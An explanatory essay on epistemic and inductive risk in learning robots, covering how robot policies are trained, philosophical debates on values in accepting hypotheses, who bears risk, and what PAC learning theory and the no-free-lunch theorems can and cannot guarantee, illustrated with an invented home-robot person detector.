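# Epistemic risk in learning robots: why harmful errors are hard to foresee, and what research can do about them

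## What is a learning robot, and why does it need to learn?

A learning robot gets some of its behaviour from training on data or experience, whereas other robots follow rules that an engineer wrote by hand. A welding arm on a car assembly line repeats one programmed path, so its programmer knows in advance where the arm will be at any moment. To build a learning robot that folds towels, developers collect examples of towel folding and run a training procedure on them, without writing out the finger movements themselves. The resulting program folds towels, including many that were not in the examples.

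The robot will also fail on some towels, and its developers cannot predict which ones. This hardly matters with towels, but when a robot works next to people, a wrong conclusion drawn from data can lead to an injury. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, called this exposure to error "epistemic risk" and asked for research to help people foresee such machines' harmful errors and deal with them selectively.

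### Policies, training data and tests

A learning robot's policy is the learned rule that turns what it senses into what it does next. In most recent robots the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs motor commands. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, uses a fairly small network for balance and posture. The network has 10 million adjustable numbers and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

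Training changes these numbers step by step until the network's outputs on a collection of examples, the training data, come close to what the developers want. The data therefore determine much of the behavior that a programmer's instructions would determine in an ordinary machine. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* reports that the company taught a network design previously used for logistics to fold laundry by adding only a dataset, without changing the design or the training settings. Comparing the code of the two networks would therefore not reveal that one of them can fold towels.

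A policy that does well on its training data may have learned accidental features of those examples. Developers therefore hold back other examples, the test set, and measure the policy's error rate, the fraction of them it gets wrong. The test set is supposed to measure generalisation, the ability to do well on cases outside the training data. Marino and Tamburrini (2006) explain in *Learning robots and human responsibility* that when a machine does at least as well on the test examples as on the training examples, its makers take this as evidence that it will do well on all the cases nobody has looked at. This evidence can be misleading, because a policy can overfit the training and test data together if neither represents the job properly. A policy overfits when it suits the examples at hand at the expense of the wider class they came from. Engineers speak of distribution shift when the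 situations a robot meets in use differ from those of its training or testing.

### Three ways to learn

In supervised learning, the developers supply examples with the right answer attached. Marino and Tamburrini describe a program that learns to recognise tigers from pictures of tigers and other things. Robot developers use this method mostly for perception. People mark the pedestrians, cups or door handles in many thousands of images, and the network learns to mark such objects in new images.

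Imitation learning replaces the label with a demonstration. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, the system records the camera images and the operator's actions at each moment, and training brings the policy's choices close to the operator's. The method needs many demonstrations. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in Shanghai where the company AgiBot has remote-controlled robots rehearse tasks in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. Figure also collects video of people doing everyday things, through a smartphone app and wearable cameras. Levi reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that, according to the company, more than 86,000 people contribute each week.

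In reinforcement learning, the robot tries an action, a formula called a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. A robot that learned to walk this way in a real room would fall thousands of times, so developers usually run the trials in simulation. Choosing the reward function also takes skill. Figure trained its balance network to follow over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement instead of writing separate reward functions for walking, turning, crouching and reaching. The training used more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel.

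Simulation has a drawback that directly affects safety, which Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem. The Hindustan Times article explains that a robot can perfect a routine in a simulator but then perform it like a blindfolded gymnast, doing well only until something such as a kerb or a small child gets in the way.

Many of the newest robots run on a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. The first version of Figure's Helix had two parts. According to New Equipment Digest's *Helix*, a slower part interpreted the scene and a command such as "Pick up the gasket", and a faster part turned the interpretation into movement by sending 200 commands a second to an upper body that could move in 35 independent ways. Developers of these models typically start with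 a network that others have already trained on images and text, then train it on robot data, and finish with examples of the particular task. The long first stage is called pretraining, and the last is called fine-tuning.

Some manufacturers freeze a robot's policy before selling it, so the customer's robot runs the same network that the developers tested. Others let the policy keep changing after the sale. Owners of NEO, a home humanoid sold by 1X, can book a session in which an employee remotely steers the robot through a chore it has not mastered. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, each session also improves the underlying model. This makes the robot more capable, but its policy may no longer be the one that was tested before the sale.

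### Why robots among people have to adapt

If learning causes errors that nobody can list in advance, an obvious option is to build robots that don't learn. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini considered two ways to make robots safe by keeping them away from people.

Factories already use one of them. A fence or locked cell separates the robot from the workers, so the arm's movements pose little danger as long as nobody enters. The paper concedes that this policy sometimes fails, since a significant number of factory accidents involve robots. It is still workable for a huge number of machines. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. But the policy cannot work for a robot that has to do its job in someone's bedroom.

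The other way is to let the robot operate among people, with one overriding rule to avoid all contact with them. The 2008 article calls this an unsociable robot. The rule is hard to carry out because the robot must react in real time and plan the motion of many joints at once, and the known methods became much less reliable as the surroundings grew more cluttered. Even if engineers solved these problems, the robot could not help a frail person out of a chair or pull anyone from a collapsed building, because assisting or rescuing people requires approaching and touching them.

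Homes and offices differ from one another and change from day to day, so a programmer cannot write a rule for every arrangement of furniture and people. Marino and Tamburrini concluded that robots in such places will probably have to learn general rules of behaviour from experience.

This last step is weaker than the others, because contact with people does not by itself require learning. Some robots serve people on fairly fixed routines. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, mentions autonomous wheelchairs that carry passengers between floors at Narita Airport, possibly along predetermined routes. Hand-written rules fail when the task is too varied. Later evidence supports the 2006 and 2008 articles on that point, since every leading company that Rivière and Denain found working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts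 from a pretrained network. For simpler jobs, such as picking goods in a warehouse, Rivière and Denain report that purpose-built systems already work well.

### What learned robots do in 2026

In 2008 the authors could still observe that learning played only a limited part in the behaviour of whole robots. Some learning algorithms had done well on narrow tasks, but roboticists had not widely adopted them. Training now shapes nearly everything that the most ambitious robots do with their hands. When the Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned pretrained network with networks trained for single tasks, over 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the pretrained one did as well or better on nearly all tasks. Reliability is another matter, and it depends heavily on how much the surroundings vary. Rivière and Denain collected these success rates:

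| Task | Conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Picking goods and unloading boxes | Commercial use in warehouses | Over 99%, on roboticists' estimates |
| Folding napkins (DYNA Robotics) | One 24-hour run, over 850 napkins | 99.4% |
| Sorting packages at a conveyor belt (Figure) | One-hour demonstration | About 95% |
| Folding clothes (Physical Intelligence) | Company's own trials | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
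| Mixed challenge tasks, among them turning a key in a lock (Physical Intelligence) | Mostly under nine hours of training data per task | About 52% on average |

The rows measure slightly different things, and companies produced most of the figures, but the direction is clear enough. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, explains why on its website: a robot can succeed with very little generalisation if it never leaves one building and handles objects whose positions are set in advance.

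The warehouse successes also rely on the old safety measure of keeping robots away from people. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows thousands of kinds of goods, works in a zone without people and calls for human help when it cannot handle an item. When BMW tried Figure's humanoid at its plant in South Carolina in 2025, the robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, and BMW put up extra safety barriers and partitions for it. So the highest reliability figures are little evidence of how a learned policy behaves when somebody is standing next to the robot.

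Robots already move among people on streets. Self-driving cars are in widespread commercial use, and the developers Wayve and Waymo train theirs partly in learned simulations of traffic to prepare them for very unusual situations. Wheeled robots deliver restaurant meals in parts of Japan at about 7 km/h. They are mostly reliable, but they occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road, and their operators keep them to small zones. Rivière and Denain think navigation allows more error than handling objects, since a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

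Homes are the hardest place for a robot to work. In September 2026 Figure published a trial of a new network, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes around San Francisco where the company had collected no data. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure used one frozen version of the network for each task, tested it on toys, towels and bedding that were not in the task-specific training data, and set the scoring rules beforehand. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, fold towels or make a bed. A run counted as a failure if the robot only partly finished the job or if a person stepped in for safety.

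Levi reports that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. An otherwise identical network without the pretraining on human video succeeded in about 9%. That is a large gain in generalisation, though Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that these are company figures without independent peer review. The 183 failures would be more relevant to a question about harm, but the success rate doesn't distinguish between them. It counts a duvet corner left too low the same as a run that a supervisor stopped to protect somebody.

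Makers promise less of the robots that customers can order. 1X's NEO is meant to do only basic chores unaided when the first owners get it, and 1X has blocked cooking entirely at the start. In an early press trial, a human operator steered NEO throughout, yet it took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that more than 60% of all robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research. Robots that use learned skills to handle objects on their own near people are therefore still rare, and almost no long records of their mistakes exist.

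### A home robot and its two kinds of error

An example with an invented robot and invented numbers makes the errors easier to count. An assistive robot in an elderly woman's flat makes 1,000 arm movements a week, for example to clear the table or hand her a glass. A person is within reach of the arm during 50 of them. Before every movement, a learned detector uses the camera images to report whether anyone is within reach. If it reports a person, the arm stops; otherwise, the arm moves.

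The detector can make two kinds of error. A false negative means it misses a person, as when the woman has her hand on the table, the detector reports nobody, and the arm swings across. A false positive stops the arm needlessly, as when the detector mistakes a coat on a chair in an empty room for a person. False negatives can happen only in the 50 movements with somebody in reach, and false positives only in the other 950.

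A detector that always reported a person would never miss anybody, but the robot would never lift a cup. If the detector never reported anyone, the arm would keep working all week and the detector would be right in 950 cases out of 1,000, an error rate of 5%, but it would miss the woman every time.

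## What is epistemic risk, and when does it become a risk to people?

An error rate counts mistakes regardless of their consequences, which is why the detector that never reports anyone can score so well. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini distinguished whether a robot has learned something false from whether anyone gets hurt as a result.

### Wrong conclusions and harmful ones

A robot's training data are finite and usually contain some mistakes, such as a mislabelled image. The robot has to infer from them a rule for every situation it will meet, but many different rules fit the same examples. Ten dots on a graph, for instance, may fit a straight line and a wavy curve equally well, even though the two predict different positions for the eleventh dot. Training settles on one rule using assumptions that the data cannot prove, such as the assumption that the flats where the robot will work resemble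 those in its training images. *Learning robots interacting with humans* calls these assumptions background hypotheses and stresses that they are conjectures. Marino and Tamburrini had already remarked that justifying them seems as hard as solving the philosophical problem of induction, the question of what entitles anyone to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones.

Epistemic risk is the risk that a learner has drawn a wrong conclusion from its data, whatever the consequences. Practical risk is the part of epistemic risk in which acting on the wrong conclusion can harm someone or something. For example, a robot that mistakes a blue towel for a grey one has made a harmless error.

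The difference is easy to write in symbols. Let x be the camera images before an arm movement, y the truth about whether somebody is within reach, and f(x) the detector's report. The error rate is the probability that the report differs from the truth:

error rate = P(f(x) ≠ y)

The expected harm multiplies the probability of each kind of error by its cost, c, and adds the results:

expected harm = c(miss) × P(f(x) = nobody, y = person) + c(stop) × P(f(x) = person, y = nobody)

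If both costs are 1, the two formulas give the same number. So anyone who judges a detector by its error rate alone treats a missed person and a needless stop as equally bad.

Suppose that a needless stop costs 1 unit, for a few seconds' delay, and that a missed person costs 99 units on average, counting the many misses in which the arm happens to pass her by. These costs are invented, like the rest of the example. Over a week of 1,000 movements, 50 of them with the woman in reach, four detectors would compare as follows:

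| Detector | Missed people | Needless stops | Error rate | Harm per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 1% | 10 units |
| B | 10 | 0 | 1% | 990 units |
| Never reports anyone | 50 | 0 | 5% | 4,950 units |
| Always reports a person | 0 | 950 | 95% | 950 units |

Detectors A and B both make ten errors a week. Each of A's errors stops the arm unnecessarily, while each of B's lets it move when the woman is within reach. B makes this error one in five of the times she is within reach. With the harms assumed here, B does slightly more harm than the detector that always reports a person, even though that detector is wrong 95% of the time.

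Whether an error is a miss or a false alarm is only a rough guide to how much harm it does. A miss is harmless if the woman's hand lies at the far end of the table and the arm swings the other way, while a needless stop can be dangerous if the robot is steadying her as she gets up from a chair. A fuller formula would let the cost depend on the situation x as well as on the kind of error, but someone would then have to know the cost in situations that nobody has listed.

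Learning theory does not establish how harmful a learner's errors will be. Marino and Tamburrini looked at "probably approximately correct" learning, a branch of the theory that works out when a learner will, with high probability, have a small error rate. They pointed out that such a result leaves open whether the rare remaining errors will be "particularly disastrous". It limits only the probability of an error, P(f(x) ≠ y), which counts all errors equally, however harmful they are.

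### Where the idea came from

People worried about learning machines long before robots could learn. In 1960, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener described his concerns in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science*. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Programs that improved at draughts by playing it already existed, and he imagined the same technique applied to war. He warned that if the rules for scoring a war game did not match what a country really wanted, a machine that had learned from the game might win on points and destroy everything the country cared about. He also thought that because machines work so much faster than people, people might not understand a machine's behaviour until long after they could have done anything about it.

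Marino and Tamburrini also worried about speed, noting that a robot may finish a complicated chain of planning before any human observer can understand what it is doing. But Wiener's war machine goes wrong because people gave it the wrong goal. The home robot may have a sensible goal, to clear the table without touching anyone, and still hit the woman because it has drawn a false conclusion about where she is.

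In 2006 Marino and Tamburrini used "epistemic limitations" to mean limits on what people can know about a learning robot's future behaviour. They observed that a buyer would like the user manual to guarantee how the robot will behave under normal conditions, but that the manufacturer may be unable to do so. Their main interest was legal and moral. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued in 2004 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for damage that nobody could predict, and Marino and Tamburrini wanted to show that the law had ways of dealing with such damage.

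Marino and Tamburrini, writing with Santoro, introduced the term "epistemic risk" in their 2008 article. The European Union funded the article through ETHICBOTS, a project on the ethics of robots, bionic devices and software agents. Tamburrini also co-wrote the project's volume of case studies, *Techno-Ethical Case-Studies in Robotics, Bionics, and Related AI Agent Technologies* (Weber, Capurro and colleagues, 2008). The new term improved on "limitation", which describes only what people don't know, because "risk" also covers what could happen as a result.

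### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science had been discussing a similar problem for decades. William James observed in the 1890s that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims, since a person who believes nothing makes no mistakes but also learns nothing. Richard Rudner applied this idea to science in 1953. He argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrated Rudner's point with a batch of roller-skate ball bearings and a batch of polio vaccine. Even if tests made it equally probable that the bearings were sound and that the vaccine contained no live virus, it could be reasonable to ship the bearings and hold back the vaccine.

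Carl Hempel later called this inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, explains it with a study of whether a chemical causes cancer. The researchers must choose how unlikely a result has to be by chance alone before they count it as evidence that the chemical causes cancer. With a looser threshold, they will wrongly link more harmless chemicals to cancer, and with a stricter one, they will miss more chemicals that cause it. They can use statistics to calculate how often each mistake will occur at a given threshold, but not to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one dangerous chemical.

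Heather Douglas, the philosopher who did most to revive this argument after 2000, distinguished two roles for values. Values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but they may not stand in for evidence, so the argument does not permit scientists to believe whatever suits them. The home robot's designers may demand very strong evidence before the detector reports that nobody is there, because missing a person could cause serious harm. But they may not treat their wish for a faster robot as evidence that the table is clear.

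Setting the detector's sensitivity is such an inductive-risk decision, though the Naples researchers reached this idea from a different direction. Their 2008 article cites many learning theorists but not Rudner, Hempel or Douglas. Philosophers who later applied inductive risk to machine learning seem to have paid equally little attention to the Naples work. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, cites Rudner and Douglas but none of the three Naples researchers. He studied software that estimates whether a convicted person will reoffend, which American judges have used in sentencing. A false positive may keep someone in prison who would have committed no further crime, and a false negative may lead to the release of someone who goes on to hurt a stranger. Biddle argues that such systems carry value judgments much as human decisions do, because the developers who build them have to choose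 between errors like these.

Koray Karaca made a more technical case in 2021 about binary classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, such as patients with and without a disease. Developers often assign a penalty to each kind of mistake, and the training procedure then searches for the classifier with the lowest total penalty. The data cannot determine those penalties, so Karaca concludes that developers have to make social value judgments while they build the model, before anyone uses its output. The person detector is a binary classifier too. If its developers minimise the error rate without thinking about penalties, they have still given both kinds of mistake the same penalty.

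Biddle also helped to give "epistemic risk" a second meaning. In *The Geography of Epistemic Risk* (2017), he and Rebecca Kukla used it for the risk of error at any stage of producing knowledge, including the stages before anyone has a hypothesis to accept. A poor choice of categories or data can cause harm even if every later step is correct. Suppose the home robot's developers define "within reach" as within 80 centimetres of the arm when it starts to move. A visitor who is a metre away and walking towards the table does not count. The detector correctly reports nobody, the visitor takes one more step, and the arm hits her. The detector has made no error by the formula above, because the mistake is in the definition of y. The narrower concept does not cover this kind of mistake, which matters more for robots than for most software because people near a robot keep moving.

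### Jeffrey's objection

Rudner's argument shows that scientists must make value judgments if their job is to accept and reject hypotheses. Jeffrey thought their job was instead to report how probable each hypothesis is on the evidence and leave the decisions to the people who have to act.

His main reason was that people can use the same hypothesis to make different decisions. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate children and a vet deciding whether to vaccinate pet monkeys might both rely on the statement "this vaccine is free from active polio virus." The evidence for it may be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis for every purpose, the doctor would be relying on evidence too weak for children, but if he rejects it, the vet would lose a vaccine with enough evidence for monkeys. The strictest standard anyone could need would be too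 strict for everyone with less at stake. If the scientist gives a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each weigh the consequences for themselves.

A detector can follow this advice by reporting a 0.5% probability that someone is within reach and leaving the decision to the program that controls the arm. Jeffrey used the standard rule for such decisions, which is to choose the action with the best expected result. If p is the probability that a person is there, moving has an expected harm of 99 × p and stopping has an expected harm of 1 × (1 − p). Moving is better when p is below 1 in 100, so at 0.5% the arm should move. If the arm is carrying a kettle of boiling water, a miss might cause 999 units of harm. Moving is then better only when p is below 1 in 1,000, so at 0.5% the arm should stay where it is. If the detector had reported only "nobody", the program would not have had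 the probability it needed to make these decisions. This is why Jeffrey's proposal is good engineering advice, whatever its merits as an account of science.

But reporting a probability does not free the robot from value judgments. Jeffrey compared an ordinary bet with a decision to skate on a frozen lake. A gambler who is fairly sure of something can stake a little money on it, but a skater "cannot arrange to fall in only part way" if the ice breaks. The home robot is in the skater's position, because after the detector has reported its probability, the arm still has to move or stay still. The robot can move slowly, so that a collision would hurt less, or look again from another angle, but each of these takes time and leaves some risk. Choosing among them requires a judgment about how bad a collision would be compared with a delay. In science, Jeffrey could leave that judgment to the doctor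 and the vet. In the robot, the same company usually writes both the program that estimates the probability and the one that acts on it, so the judgment has only moved from one part of the software to another.

Jeffrey granted that accepting a hypothesis and acting on it are easy to confuse in industrial quality control, where everyone knows what the result is for. A detector whose only purpose is to stop a robot arm is nearly as specialised. Many newer robots have no separate detector. A vision-language-action model can go directly from images to movements, and may have no step at which a probability that someone is nearby could be read off and passed on.

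Another difficulty is that the reported probability may be wrong. Rudner had foreseen Jeffrey's move and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. In a robot, the neural network's reported 0.5% is itself a product of training. It is trustworthy only if somebody is within reach in about one in 200 of the movements for which the network reports 0.5%. The network may meet that standard in the developers' test flats but miss it badly in a flat with mirrored wardrobes. If the true figure there is 5%, the arm will follow the decision rule correctly and move when it should have stopped.

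A single probability also doesn't show why the detector is uncertain. Engineers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from chance or from information missing from the situation itself. If a tablecloth hides the woman's hand, more training images of hands under tablecloths won't make it visible, though a second camera might. They call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from gaps in the detector's knowledge that more data could reduce, as when the training images contained nobody in a wheelchair. Epistemic risk is broader than epistemic uncertainty, because it covers both kinds of uncertainty and also cases where the detector is wrong but reports almost no uncertainty of either kind. Those cases are the most dangerous for the woman, since nothing in the report would make the arm slow down or stop.

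When probabilities are this doubtful, one alternative is to ignore them and prepare for the worst. The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed the minimax rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For the home robot, the worst outcome is a loss of 99 units if it moves and 1 unit if it stops, so a robot that applied minimax to each movement separately would never move. Jeffrey called the rule an "unprofitable extreme of caution" as a general policy, though he conceded that maximum caution is sometimes right and that nobody had a good account of when. Robot makers still have to decide when it is right for each product, as 1X did when it blocked its home robot from cooking.

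### Who bears the risk?

The costs discussed so far have been numbers, with no account of who bears them. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, note that the European Union's AI Act defines risk much as the expected-harm formula does, by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. They consider this definition too coarse for reducing risks and borrow a finer analysis from research on natural disasters. It divides a risk into the hazard (the source of the harm), the exposure (who or what the harm could reach) and the vulnerability (how badly it would affect them). A volcano, for example, is a hazard, but if nobody lives near it, there is no exposure and therefore no risk.

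In the flat, the hazard is the robot's arm moving on a false conclusion. The exposure is the 50 movements a week made with somebody in reach, and the vulnerability depends on who that person is. A knock that might bruise a healthy visitor could break an elderly woman's wrist. Nobody can list the detector's errors in advance, but exposure and vulnerability can be reduced without such a list. For instance, the robot could clear the table after she has gone to bed.

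Zanotti and colleagues also point out that a small hazard can become a large risk when exposure is high. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an improved detector misses a person only once in a million movements. One robot making 1,000 movements a week would first miss someone after about 19 years on average. If the manufacturer puts the same robot in 10,000 homes, the robots will together miss someone about ten times a week. The risk to each household is tiny, but the manufacturer can be nearly certain that somebody will soon be exposed to danger.

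The robot bears none of this risk in any sense that matters here, because its owner or maker pays for the repair if a collision damages it. The maker risks money and reputation and also earns the profit. The woman bears physical risk but gets a cleared table in return. A visiting neighbour also bears some physical risk, gets nothing in return, and may not know that the robot learns.

Scientists sometimes bear the risk of being wrong themselves. Magnus recalls Barry Marshall, who suspected in the early 1980s that bacteria cause stomach ulcers and swallowed a vial of them to find out. He fell ill, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery. Marshall risked his own health and career on his judgment of the evidence. The engineers who set the home robot's threshold are putting the woman at risk, and probably not themselves.

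It may even be unclear whose judgment the threshold reflects. Magnus argues that anyone who forms a belief risks error, but that the balance between the possible errors need not reflect that person's values. A hospital technician who follows a standard blood test relies on trade-offs that other people made, perhaps long ago. Users of commercial software often cannot inspect the trade-offs. Magnus also imagines an engineer on a deadline who ships whatever works, so that the balance of errors may reflect nobody's values. A robot maker could easily end up with such a balance by reusing a person detector from a warehouse, because the detector's sensitivity was chosen for healthy workers who knew to keep clear.

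One remedy would be to let the owner adjust the setting. A frail woman living alone might accept many needless stops, while a young couple might prefer a faster robot. This fits Jeffrey's point that people with different stakes should make their own decisions from the same evidence. The neighbour would benefit less, because they would be relying on a setting the owner chose to suit themselves.

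## Can learning theory guarantee what a robot will do?

To set a detector's threshold well, the home robot's makers need to know how often the detector will be wrong in flats where nobody has tested it. Learning theory provides guarantees about the error rate in untested cases, as long as those cases come from the same source as the training examples. The mathematics is sound, but robot makers can rarely check that its conditions hold.

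### Probably approximately correct learning

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning in 1984. In his framework, a fixed but unknown probability distribution produces the cases a learner will meet. The learner receives random examples from this distribution, labeled with the right answers, and picks one rule from a class of candidates that the developers chose beforehand. ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of picking a rule that exceeds it. A class is PAC-learnable if some procedure can meet any ε and δ above zero, whatever the distribution and whichever rule in the class is true, without the computing time growing impractically fast.

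The simplest guarantee covers a finite class of |H| rules, one of which makes no errors at all. Training picks any rule that fits all m examples. The number of examples it needs follows in four steps:

1. Call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε.
2. It therefore fits all m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
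3. The class contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
4. Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose the detector has 20 on/off settings, which allow 2^20, or about a million, possible rules. For an error rate of 1% (ε = 0.01) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives 1,686 examples. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 69 examples, but cutting the error rate to 0.1% takes ten times as many.

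A 1% error rate allows an average of ten errors in the home robot's 1,000 weekly movements, and they may all fall on the 50 movements with somebody in reach, as detector B's did. The makers could apply the formula to those movements alone, in which case 1,686 examples with a person in reach would limit the misses to 1% of such movements, or about one every two weeks. Since only one movement in 20 has a person in reach, the robot would have to make about 33,700 movements to collect those examples.

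### Classes with infinitely many rules

The formula doesn't work for an infinite class, and even a detector with a threshold that can take any value has infinitely many rules. The Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this problem before Valiant's work. Their measure, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, is the largest number of cases that the rules in a class can label in every possible way.

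A detector might report a person whenever a heat sensor reads above some threshold. Moving the threshold can give any single reading either label. But no threshold makes the detector report a person at 20 degrees and nobody at 30, so the class of such detectors has a VC dimension of 1, even though there are infinitely many possible thresholds. Suppose the detector instead uses two readings, plotted as a point on a plane, and separates "person" from "nobody" with a straight line. The dimension is then 3, because a line can divide three points in all eight ways if they don't lie on one line, but can't divide any four points in all sixteen.

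The number of examples needed then grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. If the dimension is infinite, no number of examples gives a guarantee that holds for every distribution. Even a class with a single adjustable number can have infinite VC dimension. For example, a sine wave with adjustable frequency can match any labels on any number of suitably placed points, because its frequency can be increased without limit.

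For large neural networks, these formulas give numbers too large to be useful in practice. Figure's balance network has 10 million adjustable numbers. If each took up 16 bits, there would be 2^160,000,000 possible networks, and the finite-class formula would give about 11 billion examples for the same 1% and 95%. Networks often generalise from far fewer examples than the formula gives, but a maker who relies on this and trains on fewer no longer has the formula's guarantee.

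### What the makers cannot check

Marino and Tamburrini doubted that PAC guarantees could certify a robot, partly because the theory assumes that the class contains a rule very close to the true one. Nobody can write down the true rule for recognising a tiger, so nobody can check whether a given class contains a rule close to it. They also objected that the theory assumes no training pictures are mislabelled.

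Later theory partly resolves both objections. "Agnostic" learning drops the assumption of a perfect rule and guarantees only that a rule's error rate in use will be close to its error rate in training. In the example with 2^20 rules, it takes about 87,800 examples to bring the two within one percentage point of each other, about 52 times as many as before. The guarantee now holds even if some examples are mislabelled, but the error rate measures agreement with the labels. If the people who label the images keep overlooking hands under blankets, a detector that copies their mistake will get a perfect score.

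Every version of the theory requires examples from the right source. In PAC learning, the teacher doesn't have to choose good examples, because random ones from that source are enough. In practice, developers film the flats they can get into and rely on the background hypothesis that these are representative.

Overfitting makes that hypothesis harder to test. In a textbook study that Marino and Tamburrini cite, overfitting lowered the accuracy of learned decision trees by 10–25% on most of the problems tried. Developers can also overfit the test set by using it repeatedly. Suppose they test 100 versions of a detector on the same 50 images of people, and each version would miss 10% of people in actual use. If the versions err independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one misses no more than one person in the test. The developers would naturally ship that version, believing it misses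 at most 2% of people.

A figure in the 2008 article by Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini shows a line and a curve that fit the same points, with new data outside the sampled region. An invented example shows how learning the wrong rule could hurt someone. The home robot learns how far its arm travels after a stop command, from trials with loads of up to 1 kg. With a load of w kilograms, the arm might travel 2 + 2w centimetres (the line) or 2 + w + w² centimetres (the curve). Up to 1 kg, the two never differ by more than a quarter of a centimetre, which is too little to notice in noisy measurements. With a full 3 kg kettle, the line predicts 8 cm and the curve 14 cm. If the robot learned the line but the curve is true, the kettle travels 6 cm farther than the robot planned for.

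More data would help if it included heavy loads, but another thousand trials below 1 kg would hardly help. The makers can add the missing kind of data only if they know what is missing. In this example the gap is easy to see because the load is a single number. A camera image contains millions of numbers, and nobody can list all the ways a customer's kitchen might lie outside the sampled region.

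### A class that can be learned after all

One of Marino and Tamburrini's objections, that some simple classes are provably not PAC-learnable, needs correcting. Their example was the class of rules that join two "and" statements with an "or". For the home robot, such a rule might be that a person is in reach if the camera shows a hand and the hand is moving, or if someone is sitting in the chair and the chair faces the table.

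The result, from a 1988 paper by Leonard Pitt and Valiant, applies only to procedures that must give their answer in the same form, as two "and" statements joined by "or". It also depends on the assumption that two classes of computing problems, RP and NP, are different. RP contains problems that a computer can solve quickly using random choices, and NP contains problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

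If the procedure may write its answer differently, the class is learnable. Ordinary logic turns the rule inside out:

(a and b) or (c and d) = (a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)

The right-hand side is in 2-CNF, meaning that it is a chain of brackets joined by "and", each containing either one condition or two joined by "or". To learn such a rule, a program starts with every possible bracket and crosses off any that is false in some example with a person in reach. It never crosses off a bracket that belongs to the true rule, so the remaining brackets together fit all the examples. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 820 possible brackets, which the program can check in moments.

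Learning the 2-CNF rules takes less computation but more data. For a 1% error rate and 95% confidence, the finite-class formula gives about 57,000 examples, compared with about 4,700 for the original form. So this class is no evidence that robots face unlearnable tasks. The correction doesn't resolve the other objections, since the examples must still come from the right flats.

### Induction and the no-free-lunch theorems

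The no-free-lunch theorems, a group of results from the 1990s, seem to turn David Hume's eighteenth-century problem of induction into mathematics. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, an algorithm predicts from the previous days whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible algorithms. Each algorithm is right every morning in one history, makes one mistake in three histories, makes two mistakes in three others, and is wrong every morning in the remaining history. If all eight histories are equally likely, each algorithm is right half the time on average, no better than a coin toss. This holds both for an algorithm that expects tasty oatmeal to stay tasty and for one that expects the opposite.

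David Wolpert, who proved the best-known versions of the No Free Lunch theorems, concluded that without assumptions about the world there is no reason to prefer one algorithm to another. His later essay *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) extends this to how scientists choose between algorithms. If two scientists choose differently from the same set, the mathematics alone gives no reason to prefer one's hypothesis to the other's. Developers normally choose by cross-validation, keeping the algorithm that does best on data held back from training, but on Wolpert's reading they would be just as justified in keeping the one that does worst.

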